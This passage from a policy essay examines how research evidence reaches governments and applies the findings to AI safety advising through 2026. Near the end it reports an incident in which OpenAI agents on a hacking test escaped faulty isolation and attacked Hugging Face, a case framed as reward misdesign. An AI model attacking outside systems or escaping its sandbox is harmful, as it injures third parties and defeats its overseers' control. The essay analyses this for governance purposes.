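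About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group sent reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The estimate applies only to mayors who attended. Most invited mayors did not attend, so the increase across all the invited municipalities was roughly four points.

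Tax officials who had not attended the session also had more accurate beliefs about reminder letters if their mayor had attended, so the information seems to have spread. However, some mayors may simply have learned that the letters existed, and a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked just as well.

Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, so the result is most relevant to small administrative decisions about AI, such as whether a city should keep a public list of the AI systems it uses. It is less relevant to a law to license AI developers, which has none of those qualities. Advisers could also copy the method. ControlAI, for example, could randomly choose which parliamentarians to invite to a briefing this year, then count how many in each group asked ministers about AI. That would show whether briefings change what parliamentarians do, but not whether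 they change the law.

### American cities and their own trials

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 30 US cities that ran 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services. The trials tested letters and emails meant to get more people to do something, such as pay a bill on time. Some tested a new wording of a message the city already sent, but most tested a new message. The messages cost little, and the cities had dealt with any legal or political objections before the trials began. The researchers later asked each city department whether it had kept using the version it tested.

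Cities adopted the tested version of a letter in 27% of cases. The trial's result made surprisingly little difference, as cities adopted 30% of the versions that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had apparently done worse than the usual practice. Adoption depended far more on whether the city had already been sending a similar letter. Cities kept the new wording in 14 of the 21 cases where they had, but continued the letter in only 6 of the 52 cases where it was new.

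DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for it, but nobody automatically takes over a new one when a trial ends. Cities did not choose at random which letters were new, so new and existing letters may differ in other ways, although the gap was as large when the researchers compared trials within the same city. Academics and specialists in this kind of work had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points on average, but it was 55. City staff said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least useful kinds of help.

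This finding probably applies to AI better than the Brazilian one, because most organisations find it easier to adjust a routine than to start one. The EU, for example, made software developers liable for defects by extending an existing directive. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to create a new office, and no member sponsored its bill. Strong support from a leader can overcome inertia, as it did when Rishi Sunak set up AISI. The 27% doesn't help estimate the chances of an AI bill, though, because a city sends many letters, while a legislature may vote on frontier AI once in several years.

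### How policymakers change their minds

Even officials who read the research may misjudge it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people, most of whom they met at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

Participants estimated how much a programme, such as free school meals, would raise school enrolment, and how likely each possible result was. They then saw invented results from two more studies, with one result well above or below their own estimate. Some saw wide margins of error and some saw narrow ones. Finally, they estimated the effect again.

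The researchers compared these answers with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. If the belief and the evidence both follow a bell-shaped curve, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

The standard deviation measures uncertainty, and variance is its square. Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a rise of 4 points with the same standard deviation. Then k is 1/2, and the official should move halfway to the study's finding and expect 3 points. If the study's standard deviation is 2, its variance is 4, k falls to 1/5, and the official should move only a fifth of the way, to 2.4 points.

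Participants gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected than to results that were worse. They also paid too little attention to the margin of error. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, someone with both habits would expect an effect of 4.5 points when the evidence justified 4.1, and their range of likely values would be 31% too narrow. Neither habit was statistically significant in every version of the analysis, so the evidence for both is somewhat fragile. It was not clear that researchers were less prone to these habits than policymakers.

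Hjort and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials and found that they didn't favor good news. The officials trusted large studies more than small ones, though by less than Bayes' rule implies, and about a quarter didn't change their estimates.

Officials who read AI evaluations also face small samples. Vivalt and Coville's participants took better account of a study's precision when shown its sample size instead of a confidence interval. A minister will therefore probably understand "3 of 10 attempts" better than "30%, with an interval from 7% to 65%". The finding that people prefer good news is harder to apply to AI. Higher school enrolment is good news for almost everyone, but a model that writes excellent code may please an economics ministry and worry a security agency.

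The source of advice also matters. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, by Vivalt, Coville and KC, describes an experiment in which policymakers would accept a programme with an estimated effect 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. This may be sensible, since a local expert may know whether a programme suits the area. Policymakers' preference for local advice is also a reason for a government to employ its own AI testers, even when foreign ones publish similar results.

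### What officials and researchers say gets in the way

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies, mostly about health. The most common barriers were poor access to research (in 63 studies), unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings (54), bad timing (42), policymakers' lack of research skills (26) and cost (25). Collaboration between researchers and policymakers was among the factors that most often helped.

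These numbers show how often studies reported each barrier, not how much it mattered. The data in 109 of the studies included people's perceptions, while only 11 studies reported observations of evidence in use. Academics helped write 137 of the studies, which may partly explain why access to academic research tops the list.

The literature has grown a lot since then. *What factors influence evidence use in policy?* (2026) covers 2,199 studies from 2012 to 2022, including 379 evaluations of attempts to increase the use of evidence. The factor studies now mention most often is the relevance of the evidence, followed by an organisation's resources, skills and staff. Nduku and colleagues found only 18 evaluations with a proper comparison group, so most of the 379 probably can't show what would have happened without the attempt.

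Irrelevance, poor timing and fixed opinions usually limit the influence of AI policy reports more than lack of access does, since most reports are free online. In one trial that Nduku and colleagues reviewed, policy briefs on farming and nutrition gave readers with no opinion more accurate beliefs but had little effect on readers with strong views. Most of the British parliamentarians ControlAI met in 2024 and 2025 knew little about AI, so they may have been unusually easy to inform. As AI becomes a campaign issue, fewer politicians will be as easy to inform.

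### Bletchley, Paris and the incidents of 2026

None of these studies tested what happens when leaders stop wanting advice. AI safety allows a rough comparison, because many of the same experts gave similar warnings between 2023 and 2026 while governments' interest rose, fell and rose again.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent expert work | Public warnings of extreme risks | First full International AI Safety Report | Investigations of the Hugging Face attack |
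| US position | Signed the declaration | Refused to sign the final statement | President opposed to binding rules, senators of both parties drafting some |
| Main results | An agreement to study risks together, and new testing institutes | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | A California law on AI auditors, a voluntary US accord and a US–China channel for incidents |

According to Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories, including China. Fifteen months later in Paris, at the second summit after Bletchley, US vice-president JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

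The Paris summit is fairly good evidence that demand for advice can collapse for reasons unrelated to its quality. The International AI Safety Report, by about 100 specialists, had come out less than two weeks earlier, and the experts' evidence was no weaker than before. But Donald Trump had returned to office in January and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and governments had become more worried about falling behind their competitors.

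Britain also refused to sign in Paris, but its position was less clear, because one of its stated reasons was that the text did not deal adequately with national security. Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, saw the refusal and the renaming of AISI as a turn away from safety. She was right about discrimination, which AISI stopped working on, but her fears about catastrophic risk have proved exaggerated, since AISI kept studying loss of control and warned the Prime Minister about it in November 2026.

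American interest returned after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September. Lawmakers who seldom joined debates on AI rules reacted this time, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, said he was preparing a bill on catastrophic risks with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The same week, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products.

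OpenAI asked Congress to require testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Euronews called the request a U-turn in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026).

This revival is weaker evidence about political demand than the decline before Paris is, because the experts' evidence had changed too. In 2023 they could offer only arguments and experiments about agents escaping control, but by August 2026 they could describe an attack on a real company. More capable models, OpenAI's new position and the approaching elections also pushed politicians in the same direction. Some preparation had started earlier as well. Thune said in late July that he had been working on his bill "for quite a while".

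The renewed interest has led to few binding decisions. In *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) describes governments in late September as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". After the November elections, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, argued that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says he thinks that would be hard for any strong bill. He wants strict rules, so he has no reason to understate their chances. He expects more agreement on narrower measures, such as stopping the theft of model weights.

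### Three strategies for indifferent governments

Soon after the Paris summit, Jess Whittlestone published *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* in Transformer. She had co-written the 2021 proposal for governments to monitor AI and was by then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She recommended three strategies for safety advisers, ideally pursued at the same time. Advisers could try to raise governments' interest, propose measures that also served governments' existing goals, or prepare policies for when interest returned.

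ControlAI campaigned to raise interest and had won over more than 100 members of British legislatures before the Hugging Face attack, so it evidently didn't need a crisis to recruit them. The government still rejected the group's bill on superintelligence that autumn. When Andy Burnham announced his own plans in November, he relied on a warning from AISI.

Advisers had more success working within existing priorities while interest was low. Whittlestone suggested improving governments' ability to monitor AI, which also appeals to officials concerned with innovation or national security. AISI kept its budget after its name changed and was ready to test Mythos in April 2026. In the United States, Trump's AI Action Plan supported interpretability research and location checks on chips as part of a programme for American dominance. CAISI kept its testing role, but the administration could stop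 it from publishing the results. Advisers who studied bias had little to gain from this strategy, because neither government wanted their work.

Whittlestone insisted that a proposal presented as serving another goal must really serve it, and not use it as a pretext for safety rules. This is practical as well as honest, because an official who discovers the pretext is unlikely to trust the adviser again.

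Preparing proposals before governments are ready to act has had mixed results. The US–China channel for AI incidents came two years after researchers proposed one. In July 2026, six members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security. The Center for AI Policy's earlier bill had similar provisions, but the group had run out of money by then, and there is no public evidence that the House members used its draft. Groups that prepare early need someone to pay their staff while they wait, and donors may see few results in the meantime.

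### When advice does harm

Advice can make a government less willing to act. President Trump revoked Biden's entire order, so the reporting duties for AI developers, which experts had helped with, ended partly because they came from a Democratic White House. Politicians who adopt a proposal can also become targets, as Alex Bores did after he sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Other legislators may have noticed, though they will also have seen Scott Wiener win a seat in Congress after sponsoring two AI safety bills. Much of this opposition would probably have existed however carefully the advisers had behaved.

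More help can reduce the use of evidence. In a Canadian trial that Nduku and colleagues describe, public health departments received research summaries chosen for them and support from a specialist in applying research. Departments that had paid little attention to research used more of it, but those that already valued it used less. Few offices that deal with AI are likely to have too many specialists, but AISI might not welcome a briefing that helps a backbench MP.

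Experts can lose credibility when their predictions fail. In 1976 American health officials feared a deadly flu pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disorder in a small number of people, and the episode became a standard example of alarmist advice. In a milder case involving AI, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics still bring up the episode.

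If experts warn of a disaster, the government requires safeguards and no disaster follows, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards worked or the warning was a false alarm. Experts can limit the damage to their reputation by giving a probability and a date, and by saying in advance what would show they were wrong. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a serious attack within a year hasn't failed if none occurs, but a minister who forgets the probability may think the forecast was wrong.

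Careless language can mislead officials even when the facts are right. Many news reports said that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue" when they attacked Hugging Face. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that OpenAI had told the models to do well on a hacking test, and that calling them "rogue" confuses autonomy with a badly designed reward. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* notes that OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests. An official who blames the models may pay for research on their motives, while one who blames the test may set standards for isolating models during tests. Both could be worthwhile, but a government that can afford only one needs an accurate account of what went wrong.

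Rules that legislators write soon after an incident can miss its cause. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, from the newsletter AI Central, argues that audits, embedded evaluators and a general duty of care would not fix the faulty isolation that let OpenAI's agents out. It adds that large companies can afford these measures more easily than small ones, but does not estimate the cost. The first criticism goes too far, because an auditor or embedded evaluator could inspect the systems that isolate a model, though they might not unless the law or their contract specifically required it.
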